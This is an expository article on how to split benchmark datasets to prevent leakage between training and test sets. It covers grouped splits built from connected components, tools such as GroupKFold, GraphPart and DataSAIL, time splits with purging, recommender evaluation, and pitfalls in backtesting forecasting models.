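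In the emoji study, Gemma-3-27B replaced Mistral-Large as the winner, and the two rankings of the eight language models had a correlation of 0.76. This is a weak basis for a general claim, because two clean splits might well have produced different winners too. The clean score varied by 0.014 between repetitions, and the best four systems were within 0.018 of each other in the study's separate test of how well emojis convey emotion.

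Gupta's evidence is firmer, but only for one of two states. On Washington's purchases, lookup (87.5%) and DistilBERT (87.1%) nearly tied under the random split. DistilBERT led by 3.6 points under the grouped split, and it also led when Gupta held out later periods or whole suppliers. In California, naive Bayes stayed first throughout, though DistilBERT's lead over lookup grew from 0.7 to 5.9 points. The split also changed the comparison in the peptide data from *Refnd*, where a neural network's advantage over a linear model disappeared under a clean split.

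The photograph study has the largest reversal. With the official training data, PLONK placed 7.2 points more images in the right country than Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general vision-language model that had no training on the benchmark's dataset. With the test photographers removed from training, PLONK was 19.5 points behind. Jiang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling photographers instead of single images, and neither difference is close to zero. GPT-6.1-Sol, another general model, rose from sixth to second. (Their pretraining data may include some of these photographs, which this experiment can't rule out.)

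The order changed much less among the six systems that used the benchmark's training images. GeoRanker and PLONK swapped places with less than a point between them, the QuadTree classifier dropped to the bottom, and the other three kept their order. This helps explain the conflicting results. If all models can use the leaked information about equally well, their scores fall by similar amounts, as on the street maps. The ranking changes when some models depend on that information much more than others, and a model that wasn't trained on the training set doesn't depend on it at all.

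If a benchmark records its sources, such a reversal can be visible without a new split. On YFCC4k, GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6.4 points on photographs whose photographers were in its database but lost by 9.5 points on the rest. Both groups excluded exact copies.

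## How to split by group

Jiang and colleagues could remove the test photographers' pictures from the street-view training set because the data recorded who took each picture. Many benchmarks contain several kinds of relation between items, and two items from different sources may still be copies of each other. The usual method is to link every two items that have a relation of any kind, then split the collection without separating any linked pair.

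### The procedure

1. Decide which relations matter for the use the score is meant to predict, and choose a *key* for each. A key is a value that related items have in common, such as a story number, a patient number or the ID of a source article. If nobody recorded the relation, use a similarity score with a threshold.
2. Link every two items that share a key or whose similarity exceeds the threshold.
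3. Merge the links into *connected components*. Two items belong to the same component if a path of links leads from one to the other, however long it is.
4. Assign whole components to train, dev and test. Keep each set close to its target size and give all three a similar mix of answers.
5. Go through the links from step 2 again and check that both ends of each link are in the same set.

Missing values can create false links in step 2. If 300 items have "unknown" in the author field, a program that doesn't check for this will link them all as the work of one author.

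For step 3, programmers normally use the *union-find* algorithm. Every item starts as the representative of its own group. For each link, the program looks up the representatives of the two items and, if they differ, merges the two groups under one representative. The order of the links doesn't affect the final groups, and the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of items and links.

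### Eight items by hand

This example uses eight items from a version of the news benchmark with only yes/no questions. The items come from four stories, and the text for items 3 and 4 comes from the same newspaper article.

| Item | Event | Story | Article | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dockworkers vote on an offer | port | a | yes |
| 2 | port closes | port | b | yes |
| 3 | car factory runs out of parts | port | c | no |
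| 4 | carmaker recalls a model | carmaker | c | yes |
| 5 | carmaker replaces its chief | carmaker | d | no |
| 6 | river floods a town | flood | e | yes |
| 7 | engineers open a dam | flood | f | no |
| 8 | a mayor wins re-election | election | g | no |

The story key gives five links and the article key gives one. When two groups merge, the lower-numbered representative stays:

| Link | Representatives | Groups of two or more afterwards |
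|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 and 2 | {1, 2} |
| 1–3 | 1 and 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2–3 | 1 and 1 | no change |
| 4–5 | 4 and 5 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} |
| 6–7 | 6 and 7 | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} |
| 3–4 | 1 and 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6, 7} |

Item 8 has no links, so it forms a group by itself. Items 1 and 5 share neither a story nor an article, but the path 1–3–4–5 connects them, so putting them in different sets would separate at least one pair of linked items.

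Suppose the targets are 60% for training and 20% each for dev and test, or 4.8, 1.6 and 1.6 items. A simple rule is to take the components from largest to smallest and put each into the set furthest below its target. The group of five goes to training. The flood story could go to either of the other sets, and the makers choose test. The election item then goes to dev. All six links pass the check in step 5, but the dev set has only one item, with the answer "no". With so few components, no assignment keeps the links intact and gives each set the right size and mix of answers.

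In the full benchmark, if the chains are the only relation between items, there are 200 groups of five items each. Assigning 160, 20 and 20 groups at random gives exactly 800, 100 and 100 items. Real groups are rarely so even, and assigning the largest first tends to put large groups in training and small ones in test. If large groups are easier or harder than small ones, the test score will be skewed for a reason unrelated to leakage. Comparing group sizes across the three sets before accepting a split can reveal this imbalance.

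### What GroupKFold guarantees

scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has ready-made functions for step 4. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *GroupKFold*, the function divides the data into a chosen number of folds for cross-validation, no group spans two folds, and each group is in the test set exactly once. There must be at least as many groups as folds.

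The function balances the folds only approximately. In the documentation's example, six items in three groups of two are split into two folds, so one test set has four items and the other has two. The function also doesn't balance the answers across folds. scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* keeps the share of each class the same in every fold "as much as possible" without dividing a group. When shuffling, it only exchanges groups with a similar mix of classes, so different random seeds may give less varied splits than a user expects.

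Neither function finds the groups, so each needs one group label per item and guarantees only that items with the same label stay together. If someone passes the story names for the eight items above, there are four groups, and the function may separate items 3 and 4, which come from the same article. The correct label is the component from step 3. Each round produces only a training and a test portion, so a dev set requires a second grouped split of the training portion.

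### When most items end up in one component

Grouping passages by several relations at once can join so many of them that almost nothing is left to split. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this on six collections of documents, most of them instructions or descriptions of procedures. They linked passages with identical or nearly identical wording, then passages from the same document, then used both kinds of link together. The table gives the share of all passages in the largest component.

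| Collection | Similar wording | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (WikiHow articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI (WikiHow articles) | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

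Doc2Dial has about 65 passages per document, and one repeated sentence is enough to join two whole documents. WIQA doesn't collapse because only 63 pairs of its passages have similar wording. Zheng and Xu knew about MyFixit before they chose the other five collections, so the table doesn't show how common collapse is. They also couldn't tell whether it is caused by links between documents or by the total number of links, because both were highest in the same two collections.

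The number of components can hide the problem. MyFixit still has 5,375 of them after the merger. Zheng and Xu therefore calculate an effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of items in component $j$. A hundred equal components give 100. MyFixit gives 5.8 and Doc2Dial 1.02.

A component larger than the test set has to go into training. In Doc2Dial, that leaves 1.2% of the passages for dev and test together. MyFixit's largest component would fit into an 80% training set, but not into one of five equal folds. The test set would also contain only guides that share no wording with the main body of the collection.

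Even a few links per story can produce a giant component. Suppose each of the 200 news stories shares a company or a minister with two others on average, and the links are random. About 80% of the stories would then form one component. (For large random networks with an average of two links per story, the share $s$ solves $s=1-e^{-2s}$.) By the swap test, two stories that mention the same minister are hardly related, so the best solution here is to drop that key. If the key is justified, there are three other options.

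The simplest option is to raise the similarity threshold. This removes the weakest links and discards no data, but pairs just below the new threshold can now end up in different splits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how different future items will be. *Lo-Hi* (Steshin, 2023), a benchmark for drug discovery, tests whether models can find molecules new enough to patent, so it links molecules whose similarity exceeds 0.4 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. This threshold comes from a survey in which 143 experts from drug regulators judged 100 pairs of molecules. At a similarity of 0.4, about half of the experts considered the molecules dissimilar. With this threshold, 95% of the molecules in *Lo-Hi* form one component. A higher threshold would break it up, but the test would then include molecules that are too similar to known ones.

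Another option is to keep all items and cut some links. Cutting the link between items 3 and 4 in the small example splits the group of five into its two stories. But the two items from the same article can then end up in different sets.

The third option is to delete the items that hold the component together. Without item 3, the eight items fall into {1, 2}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8}. One item is lost, but the remaining ones can be split without breaking a link. In a large collection it isn't obvious which items to delete. Steshin writes the choice as an optimisation problem. Let $y_v^i$ be 1 if item $v$ goes into set $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises the number of items kept,

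$$\max\sum_i\sum_v y_v^i$$

under three conditions:

- Each item goes into at most one set: $\sum_i y_v^i\le 1$.
- Linked items $u$ and $v$ never go into different sets: $y_u^i+y_v^j\le 1$ whenever $i\ne j$.
- Each set $i$ reaches a minimum size $b_i$: $\sum_v y_v^i\ge b_i$.

Any item not assigned to a set is deleted. Solving the exact problem was too slow for about 6,000 molecules, so Steshin first grouped similar molecules into clusters and had the program place or delete whole clusters. For 90/10 splits, this removed 1.5% of the molecules in a dopamine receptor dataset and 3.8% in an HIV dataset. A simpler method, which splits molecules by their basic framework and then discards test molecules that are too similar to training molecules, removed 17.0% and 14.2%, respectively.

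Of these options, only deletion keeps both the threshold and the separation, and in Steshin's data it removed few items. It is less attractive if many items connect the groups, or if the connecting items are the kind the model will be used on.

### Refnd on peptides

*Refnd* combines the cutting of links with deletion. Its procedure has five steps:

1. Treat each item as a point and link two points if the distance between them is below a threshold.
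2. Find the links with an index called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which searches for an item's neighbours by moving from one nearby item to the next.
3. If the connected components are too large, divide them into communities with the Leiden algorithm. A community has many links inside it and few to the outside.
4. Assign whole communities to training or test.
5. Delete every training item that still has a link to a test item. The paper calls this optional step post-filtering.

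To get a dev set, the researchers ran the procedure again on the training portion.

Comparing every pair of 11,059 sequences takes about 61 million comparisons, and the number grows with the square of the collection size. Searching with the HNSW index takes much less work, and its time grows roughly as $n\log n$. The standard index limits how many neighbours it stores per item, so *Refnd* keeps its own list of the links it finds and never discards a candidate below the distance threshold. The search is still approximate and can miss a few links.

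The paper tests the method on 11,059 peptides with known strength against the bacterium *E. coli*. A pretrained protein model turned each sequence into a list of 960 numbers. A linear model and a small neural network then used these numbers to predict the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. The researchers compared splitting at random, by clusters from MMseqs2 (a standard tool for grouping protein sequences), and with *Refnd*. Both grouped methods used a threshold of 50% sequence identity. The researchers trimmed the training sets of the other two splits to the size of *Refnd*'s and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured strength on the test set.

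| Split | Linear model | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

The three splits ranked in the same order for every seed. The network's score fell by 0.159 from the random split to *Refnd*, and the linear model's fell by 0.083. The linear model's small lead in the last row is weak evidence that it does better there, because each score varied by almost 0.04 between seeds.

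The paper attributes the network's lost advantage to leakage, but another of its results fits this explanation less well. In one random split, the network still led by 0.498 to 0.448 on the 231 test peptides that had no training sequence above the 50% limit. This sample is small and comes from a single split, so it doesn't refute the explanation, but the network may also have some advantage on unfamiliar peptides.

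MMseqs2 left many test peptides with a training sequence above the 50% limit, even though no cluster was divided. Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues (2023) explain in *GraphPart* that tools such as MMseqs2 choose one representative per cluster and compare other sequences only with that representative, so two sequences in different clusters can be nearly identical. These clusters are useful for thinning out a collection by keeping only the representatives, but they don't guarantee a clean split.

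Post-filtering removed a fifth of the collection, leaving about 8,870 peptides on average in the three *Refnd* sets, although the paper describes the number of items removed as small.

The paper recommends setting the threshold so that distances from test to training items match those expected in use, much as Linnenbrink and colleagues do for maps.

### GraphPart and DataSAIL

GraphPart prevents giant components from forming. Teufel and colleagues wrote it for protein, DNA and RNA sequences, but it accepts any measure of similarity. It compares all pairs and merges the most similar items into clusters, but skips a merger if the new cluster would have more items, in total or of any one class, than one fold should hold. It then distributes the clusters over the folds so that the classes are balanced. Because it skipped some mergers, some links still run between folds. GraphPart moves an item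 if it has more links to another fold than to its own, and deletes the items with the most links across folds. It repeats this until no links between folds remain.

Biologists had usually avoided the problem by deleting sequences until no two in the collection were similar. GraphPart only has to remove similarity between folds, and on some datasets it kept over 50% more sequences than the older approach. On RNA, it kept more than 95% of the data. As the researchers made the similarity limit stricter, GraphPart kept nearly everything up to a critical point, then deleted large numbers of sequences, and finally lost entire folds. It also puts separating the folds ahead of balancing them, and in one RNA collection it failed to spread one of the 13 classes evenly.

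DataSAIL doesn't forbid links between sets. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, define the leakage of a split $\pi$ as the total similarity between items in different sets:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{\{x,x'\}}[\pi(x)\ne\pi(x')]\cdot\operatorname{sim}(x,x')$$

The bracket is 1 if the two items are in different sets and 0 otherwise. DataSAIL looks for the smallest total among splits that meet the target sizes. If the user asks, it also keeps the share of each class similar in all sets. Joeres and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best solution. DataSAIL therefore groups the items into a fixed number of clusters, for example 50, and solves the problem for the clusters. In one test, using more than 150 clusters brought no further improvement.

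They warn against leaving out the condition on classes if similar items tend to have the same answer. The split with the lowest total might then have most of the "yes" items in training and most of the "no" items in the test set, and the score would be too low.

Minimising the total similarity between splits can favour a different split from limiting the similarity of any one pair. Suppose one split separates a single pair of exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and another separates 100 pairs with a similarity of 0.05 each. The totals are 1 and 5, so DataSAIL, which minimises the total, would choose the first split, but GraphPart, which enforces a limit, would reject it. For benchmarks of questions, a limit seems the better choice, because a single exact copy can reveal an answer that even 100 weakly similar questions probably wouldn't.

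In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compare DataSAIL with splits that other researchers had published with their data. Their score is $L(\pi)$ divided by the total similarity of all pairs. A random 80/10/10 split puts the two members of a pair in different sets for 34% of pairs, so it should score about 0.34, and most of the random splits they examined score between 0.31 and 0.35. DataSAIL reduced the score from 0.31 to 0.18 on a dataset of water solubility, but only from 0.33 to 0.29 on one of molecules' electronic properties. Of the published splits, only that of PINDER, a dataset of interacting proteins, scored better than DataSAIL's (0.007 against 0.014). The comparison favours DataSAIL because it was built to minimise this score.

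### Items with two independent keys

Some items combine two things that may each be new when the model is used. A voice recording has a speaker and a sentence, and a drug assay has a molecule and a protein. If the model will face new speakers reading new sentences, the test set must share neither speakers nor sentences with the training set.

Suppose 100 speakers each read the same 100 sentences, which gives 10,000 recordings. Connected components are no help, since the shared sentences link every speaker to every other. One can instead split the speakers 80/10/10, split the sentences 80/10/10, and keep a recording only if its speaker and its sentence are in the same set:

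| | 80 training sentences | 10 dev sentences | 10 test sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training speakers | **6,400 train** | 800 | 800 |
| 10 dev speakers | 800 | **100 dev** | 100 |
| 10 test speakers | 800 | 100 | **100 test** |

Only the recordings on the diagonal survive. If the two splits are independent, the surviving share is

$$0.8^2+0.1^2+0.1^2=0.66$$

The other 34% must be discarded. The test set shrinks from the planned 10% of the data to $0.1^2=1\%$, or 1.5% of the remaining items. With a third independent key, 51.4% of the items would remain and the test set would be 0.1% of the data.

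Getting about 1,000 test recordings requires holding out about $\sqrt{0.1}\approx32\%$ of the speakers and 32% of the sentences. Doing the same for the dev set leaves 36 speakers and 36 sentences for training, which cuts the training set from 6,400 recordings to 1,296. The losses are smaller if each speaker reads only a few sentences and the makers keep those sentences together. DataSAIL can split by two keys, but it too discards items whose keys end up in different sets. Joeres and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for lost data, which their program doesn't yet have.

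The discarded recordings should stay out of training, but they can serve as two extra test sets. The 800 in which test speakers read training sentences can be used to test performance on new speakers with familiar sentences, and another 800 can be used for familiar speakers with new sentences.

Separating one key at a time also shows which one the model relies on. *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* does this for models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a given molecule. These are the results for FusionESP, the most accurate model on the original split:

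| Kept apart | Accuracy | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 93.3% | 73.8% |
| Similar enzymes | 88.9% | 73.7% |
| Similar molecules | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Both | 72.8% | 73.3% |

The model scored 4.4 points lower on new enzymes, at 88.9%. On new molecules, it did no better than a rule that always answers "no", and separating the enzymes as well made no further difference. Grouping only by enzyme would therefore have hidden nearly all of the drop in performance.

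### Questions built from other questions

A multi-step question can share a step with a question that otherwise looks different. MuSiQue is a collection of 24,814 questions that each require two to four steps. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). A training question about where the first President of Namibia was born would teach the model the first step. A group key based on the wording of the full question could miss this overlap.

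Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, therefore choose their keys at the level of the parts. Two questions overlap if they have any of these in common:

- a single-step question
- the answer to a single-step question
- the paragraph that supports a single-step question

The second key is strict. For example, it treats two questions as related if each has a step whose answer is England, though a shared answer usually reveals little. Strict keys make giant components more likely, and here one single-step question can be part of up to 100 longer ones. Trivedi and colleagues search step by step, rather than using components, for a training set of the desired size that overlaps as little as possible with the rest. They then delete the questions outside it that still overlap with it, and divide the remainder into dev and test in a similar way. By design, the training set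 of 19,938 questions doesn't overlap with the 2,417 dev and 2,459 test questions, but dev and test may still overlap somewhat.

Because the deletions come from the dev and test sets, those sets probably contain fewer questions about common subjects. They also contain more long questions. Two-step questions make up 72% of training but only 52% of dev and test. A model can therefore score lower on dev than in training for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

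Even a carefully designed split needs checking. When selecting training questions from MuSiQue, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excluded 22 that matched a dev question or one of its parts. That is about 0.1% of the training set, too few to affect a score much.

### Agents that look up earlier tasks

An AI agent that searches a store of past work can retrieve a related item during the test, even if its training data are clean. In *FocusMem*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to prevent this for an agent that completes tasks on websites. At each step, the agent retrieves up to three recordings of earlier tasks from a store of 25,737. A recording of the test task would show the agent where to click.

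Zhang and colleagues treat two tasks as matching if any one of three keys agrees:

- the task identifier, which finds the same task in two places
- the annotated instance, meaning the particular case the task is about
- the instruction template, which is the wording with its variable parts replaced by placeholders

With the third key, "find a red kettle under $40" and "find a blue lamp under $25" both become "find a [colour] [product] under [price]". The two tasks take almost the same steps, so a recording of one is close to a solution for the other.

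They use the three keys twice. Before training, they remove every recording that matches an evaluation task or a task in the store, which leaves 23,438. During training and testing, they also remove retrieved recordings that match the current task. This second filter is necessary because the store stays in use after training. During training, it also prevents the agent from retrieving a recording of the task it is practising and learning to copy it, which wouldn't help with a new task.

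A task with the same goal as a test task but a different instance and phrasing would still pass all three checks. This matters because part of the training data and the store comes from a public collection whose tasks were modelled on two of the five benchmarks in the evaluation. The recordings also come from the same websites as the test tasks, so the results apply to new tasks on familiar sites. Zhang and colleagues take this into account by comparing their method mainly with other memory methods that use the same store. Their agent scored 48.3% on average, compared with 28.5% for an agent without memory, but some of that difference comes from having seen the websites before.

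## How to split sequences in time, and the case of forecasting questions

A grouped split ignores dates, so in the news benchmark it may put a story from June in training and a story from March in the test set. Even if the two stories concern different ports and share no article, the June story could mention that the government fell in April, and a March item could ask whether the government will survive the spring. The training set then leaks the answer, which nobody had in March, even though the split kept every chain whole.

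A *time split* prevents this by putting items before a cutoff date in training and later items in the test set. Applying it takes some care, because an item in a chain usually has two dates: the day on which someone could have asked the question, and the day on which the answer became known. For a cutoff $T$, a safe rule is:

- An item may go into training if its answer was known by $T$.
- An item may go into the test set if its question date is after $T$.

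An item asked before $T$ and answered after $T$ belongs in neither the training set nor the test set. Its answer wasn't available for training at the cutoff, and a model trained on everything up to $T$ could answer it using news from after the question date.

### Leaving a gap around the cutoff

Items just after the cutoff can closely resemble items just before it. Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed *h-block cross-validation* in 1994 to address this problem in series whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The method holds out one observation at a time and also removes the $h$ observations on either side of it from training. In a series of $n$ observations, this leaves $n-2h-1$ for training, except when the held-out observation is near either end.

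In a time split, all the training data come before the test data, so a gap is needed on only one side of the test data. In the earlier series, where two points $\tau$ steps apart have a correlation of $e^{-\tau/100}$, the training data predict about 90% of the variance five steps after the cutoff, but only 10% after 115 steps.

A test should include a gap after the training cutoff if there will be a delay between the last training data and the tool's first use, but a longer gap isn't always better. If a newsroom retrains its tool every night, a month's gap makes the tool look worse than it is. If it retrains every three months, the right test period is the first three months after the cutoff, with no gap.

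Overlapping answers are another reason to drop items near the cutoff. Financial analysts often predict a return over several weeks, so each answer covers a period. *Purging* removes training examples whose answer period overlaps with that of a test example. Suppose the answer is the return over the next 20 trading days, and the test examples date from days 101 to 120. The training example from day 90 has an answer covering days 91 to 110, so purging removes it, along with the others from days 82 to 100. In cross-validation, where training also uses later data, the same rule removes days 121 to 139. An *embargo* then removes a few more days, say 140 to 144, because the inputs on those days still reflect price movements from the test period.

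### Chains that cross the cutoff

Suppose the dockworkers vote on 1 March, the port closes on 2 March, the factory halts on 8 March, the government names a mediator on 12 March and the two sides sign on 20 March. If the cutoff is 10 March, the chain crosses it, and each way of handling it has a cost:

| Treatment | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Whole chain in training | the model trains on a deal signed ten days after the cutoff |
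| Whole chain in test | other training stories from early March may mention the strike |
| Cut at the cutoff | suits the newsroom's tool, but not the analyst's, which has to handle new disputes |
| Drop the chain | no leakage, but long chains disappear more often than short ones |

How many chains this affects depends on how long they last. If 200 stories start evenly over a year, about 11 are under way on any given date if each lasts 20 days, and about 110 if each lasts 200 days.

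*Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention*, by Weytjens and De Weerdt, examines sequences that cross the cutoff between training and test data in business-process logs. These logs record the steps of cases such as loan applications and building permits, and a common task is to predict how much longer an unfinished case will take. Many researchers sort the cases by start date, test on the last ones and train on the rest. Some training cases then finish after the test period begins, so the model learns from outcomes that nobody knew at the cutoff. Weytjens and De Weerdt recommend "strict temporal splitting", which keeps a case in training only if it finished before the cutoff.

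If researchers discard the cases that cross the cutoff, the test set begins with too many short ones. If an office opens two cases a day, one lasting 10 days and the other 100, it normally has 10 short and 100 long cases open, so 9% are short. Five days after the cutoff, a test set of only new cases has five of each, so 50% are short. The mix takes 100 days to return to normal.

The remedy is to put the later steps of crossing cases in the test set and keep those cases out of training entirely. In the example, the test set then has 10 short and 100 long cases from its first day. The model receives the earlier steps of a case as input, as it would in the office, but has never trained on them.

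The end of a log has the opposite bias. The last cases may be unfinished, so Weytjens and De Weerdt drop every case that starts within a final stretch as long as the longest case in the log. The remaining cases that end in that stretch started before it and are longer than average. Weytjens and De Weerdt therefore also drop the steps of these cases that fall in the final stretch, but keep their earlier steps.

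This can use up most of a dataset, because one very long case lengthens the stretch. They suggest removing up to 5% of cases, starting with the longest. In one log of loan applications at a Dutch bank, that lowers the maximum duration from 286 days to 48, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model handles applications that take many months. Even after these removals, two of their nine logs had almost no training cases left.

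They use a looser rule for predicting the next event, because the answer is known as soon as that event happens. Everything up to the cutoff, including the early steps of unfinished cases, goes into the training set, and everything after it goes into the test set. The newsroom's tool needs this kind of split.

### Holding out each user's last action

Shops and film sites have a sequence for each user of the things that user bought or watched. The usual test of a recommender system, *leave-one-out*, holds out each user's last action and trains on all the others. It looks like a time split because each user's own history stays in order. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 75 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 77.3% used a version of leave-one-out.

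Leave-one-out is flawed because users stop at different times. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) shows this with three users on one timeline. At the time of one test action, a real system would have had only four earlier actions to learn from, but leave-one-out also trains on what the other users did afterwards.

*A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains how those later actions affect the prediction. Recommenders usually work by finding users with similar tastes. Suppose users A and B rated many of the same things, and A was last active in 2019. B stayed active and later rated many of the same things as user C, who only rated products released after 2019. The model learns that A resembles B and B resembles C, so it may recommend C's products to A for a test date in 2019,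 before those products existed.

All four models tested made such recommendations on all four datasets. The problem is common because most users are active only briefly. On the film site MovieLens, the typical user was active for less than a year of the ten-year period, and many entered all their ratings in one day.

Ji and colleagues also varied the amount of later data in the training set. Adding more sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, and the ranking of the models changed. A drop is plausible because the model can recommend products that weren't on sale yet, which take up places in the list but can't be the right answer. So this kind of leakage makes a score unreliable, but not necessarily too high.

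In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) combine the two ideas. They set one cutoff date for all users, when 90% of all actions have happened, and train only on earlier actions. Every user active after the cutoff becomes a test user, and the model has to predict that user's last action from all their earlier ones. Actions between the cutoff and the target serve as input but not as training data, much like the later steps of crossing cases in the process logs.

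Predicting only the last action gives more weight to behaviour long after the cutoff. Predicting every action after the cutoff in turn and averaging the results by user is closest to real use, according to Gusak and colleagues, but it takes more computation. Their experiments on eight datasets show that the choice of split can change both the scores and the ranking of models.

Gusak and colleagues also discuss how to choose a dev set. A second, earlier cutoff prevents leakage but withholds the most recent actions from training. Holding out some users' whole histories, or each user's last action before the cutoff, keeps more recent data in training but lets some later information leak into the dev score. They argue that this doesn't affect the final ranking, because the test set has no leakage. The test scores are therefore valid, but tuning on the leaky dev set may have led to poor settings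 for some of the models.

### Cutting at most one trajectory

Another compromise is to split only one trajectory and keep the rest whole, so that the sets are the right size. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to continue number sequences. In the simplest version, each number is the remainder after dividing a fixed combination of the previous two, such as their sum, by 127. Two consecutive numbers determine everything that follows, so the $127^2=16{,}129$ possible pairs form closed loops called orbits. The training and test examples are overlapping windows taken one step apart along an orbit, so a random split of windows would put the same transitions in both sets.

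The researchers assign whole orbits to training or test, aiming for a 70/30 split. Whole orbits rarely add up to exactly these shares, so the researchers cut at most one orbit, putting its first part in training and the rest in test. For some rules, nearly all pairs lie on one orbit, so this cut determines almost the entire split.

Windows next to the cut can still overlap with windows on the other side. In the paper's main text, the researchers state that no test sequence shares a pair of consecutive numbers with training, but in the appendix they acknowledge some leakage at the boundary and call the boundary unavoidable. A closed loop cut into two parts has two boundaries, and with windows of 20 numbers, 19 windows cross each one. The researchers could remove the overlap by purging only these windows.

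Cutting a news chain does more harm than cutting an orbit. Two windows far apart on an orbit share no pair of consecutive numbers, but every later item about the port dispute presupposes the strike, so dropping a few items next to the cut wouldn't remove the connection.

### Elections, primaries and the order of training

Forecasting benchmarks contain questions about real events, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut rates. The answers can take months to arrive, so researchers often *backtest*. They take questions whose answers are already known, restrict the model to information from before some past date, and score its forecasts.

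*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set in which "Who will win the election?" comes before "Who will win the primaries?" The first answer reveals most of the second, because a party's candidate normally has to win its primary first. The two questions may have different dates, different wording and separate entries on a forecasting site, so searching for duplicates or comparing event numbers would not link them. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test score is too high. If both are in the training set, the model can get the primary right by remembering the election result, so training rewards memory instead of forecasting.

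Sorting the training questions by date means the model learns about the primary before the election, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it also teaches the model to predict only a short way ahead. Suppose one question is settled every day, and each was asked 90 days earlier. When training reaches the question settled on 1 April, the model has already learned the answers to all those settled between January and March, so it is effectively forecasting one day ahead instead of the intended 90.

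Keeping the full 90 days would mean training on each question with a version of the model that hadn't been trained on any outcome settled after the question was asked. Sorting also works only for the first pass through the data, because by the second pass the model has already been trained on every answer. Paleka and colleagues would like a training method that penalises memorisation, but they don't have one.

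### What the date of the test gives away

A backtest can leak answers even if the model has never trained on a related question. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 can include this question because its answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer that could be known by 2025 was "no". A model that has the test date can infer this without any information about her health.

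The same applies to "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" If the question is settled years before its deadline, the answer must be "yes". Every settled question of the form "Will this happen before a distant year?" has the same answer, so a model can learn the pattern from training without reasoning about dates. Neither grouping nor a time split helps, since the pattern holds on both sides of the split.

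Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published collections. At least 3.8% of the questions in a collection that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024 had been settled early in this way. In a 2025 collection by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial to anyone who knew they had been settled by August 2024. A model that gets those 10% right and 60% of the others has an accuracy of 64%.

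Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes/no questions in a collection that Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the collection is overly specific in this way, though they call that judgement subjective.

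For questions with deadlines, their remedy is to keep only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which in practice means the deadline must have passed. This leaves fewer questions and removes long-range ones first.

### Forecast-Dojo and ALPHABET

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines grouping with a time split. It contains 1,568 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes. Each event is a chain because the model forecasts the same outcome on several dates, with access only to news published up to each date. The number of dates is roughly the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10, so an event with 49 available days gets 7.

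Randomly splitting individual forecasts would leak answers from training into test, because all forecasts for an event have the same answer. With four forecast dates per event and 80% of forecasts in training, over 99% of test forecasts would share an event with at least one training forecast. Ye, Wang and colleagues therefore assign whole events to a split and exclude events that cross either split's date boundaries. Training events must start and close between June 2025 and the end of February 2026, and evaluation events between March and the end of May 2026.

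Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, train a forecasting model on part of this collection and add a validation set, which serves as the dev set:

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-Dojo, events | 1,338 | none | 230 |
| Forecast-Dojo, forecast dates | 5,325 | none | 797 |
| ALPHABET, events | 1,028 | 80 | 230 |
| ALPHABET, forecast dates | 3,965 | 344 | 797 |

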